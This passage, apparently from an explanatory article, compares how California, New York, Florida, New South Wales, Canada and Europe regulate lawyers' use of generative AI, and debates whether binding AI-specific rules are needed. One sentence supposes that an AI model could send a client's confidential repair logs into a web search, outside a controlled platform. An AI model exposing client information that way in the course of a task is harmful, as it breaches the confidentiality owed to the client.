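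Morris proposes a trigger for telling clients about AI use that is almost identical to the one the committee removed in June. Lawyers would have to disclose use that presents a significant risk to the client's interests or materially affects the representation, but not routine use. A lawyer reading the June version would know what to consider but not when to contact the client, so Morris is probably right that the committee cut too much.

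As of early December 2026, the comments are not in force. The State Bar of California is taking another round of public comment on them through January 12, 2027. SB 574 will have taken effect by then, so California lawyers will be bound by the statute before the bar finishes its advice on how to read the professional conduct rules.

### Limits in other countries

The Supreme Court of New South Wales, in Australia, was early to limit what case material people may put into AI. Its practice note, which took effect in February 2025, restricted the use of generative AI on documents that parties obtain through subpoenas or compulsory disclosure, and on material under suppression orders. The responsible lawyer had to be satisfied that the material would stay in a controlled, confidential platform, be used only for that case and not be used to train a model. These restrictions would cover the forklift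 company's repair logs, and an assistant that put their contents into a web search would take them outside the controlled platform.

In a notice updated in 2024, Canada's Federal Court required parties, including those without lawyers, to declare when a document prepared for a case contained AI-generated content. This requirement doesn't restrict where a lawyer sends her client's information.

The Council of Bars and Law Societies of Europe (CCBE) published an advisory guide to generative AI for lawyers in 2025, but European lawyers' binding duties come from their national bar rules and data protection law. In England and Wales, the High Court's *Ayinde* judgment also relied on existing professional duties and the regulators who enforce them.

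### Whether lawyers need new rules

The American rules differ a good deal in how much of a lawyer's AI use they cover.

| | Citations | Client information | An agent's actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida's signature rule | Must exist and be accurately cited | Not covered | Not covered |
| New York's model rule, where a court adopts it | Must not be fabricated | Not covered | Not covered |
| California's SB 574 | A responsible lawyer must verify each one | May enter only systems with restricted access | Covered only by the ban on delegating the practice of law |
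| California's proposed comments | Must be real and accurately presented | Exposing it to AI can count as revealing it | Covered only by general duties of judgment and supervision |

Many bar officials think the existing duties are enough. Mohebbi and Brewer told California's trustees that the guidance and comments would remind lawyers of their obligations until AI raised issues that existing rules don't adequately address. They accepted that the rules themselves might eventually need to change. The New York State Bar Association likewise chose guidelines over binding rules in October, in a 96-page document. Morris wants more detail but still prefers general duties to a separate AI rule, because new products would soon outdate the definition it was built around.

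Sanctions over citations support this position. For three years, judges used rules that didn't mention AI to punish lawyers for citing fake cases. Holland & Hart's *Do Lawyers Need an AI Law?* similarly notes that California's lawmakers weren't "writing on a blank slate" with SB 574.

The opposing view is that general, advisory language leaves lawyers without a standard they can follow. Warren made this complaint about the New York City Bar Association's 2024 opinion. In August 2026, one of the association's own committees called for a firmer standard, a national AI framework built into the Model Rules, according to Law360's *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework*. The committee concluded that AI tools "may assist legal work but cannot substitute for professional legal judgment".

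That principle alone would settle little, because nearly every bar body already agrees with it. A national rule would be more useful if it settled the questions on which states differ, such as whether a lawyer supervises an agent under Rule 5.3 or Rule 1.1, when she needs a client's consent, and which actions a person must approve. Each state would still have to adopt the rule, and detailed provisions about connectors could be out of date before every state had done so.

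Neither approach would supply the error rates that Williams found missing. New York's model rule expects lawyers to understand an AI tool's limitations, but without those rates they would struggle to meet a binding duty to do so. Access is a better subject for a binding rule than accuracy, because a lawyer can comply with a rule about who may see her client's file by reading a contract and changing some settings.
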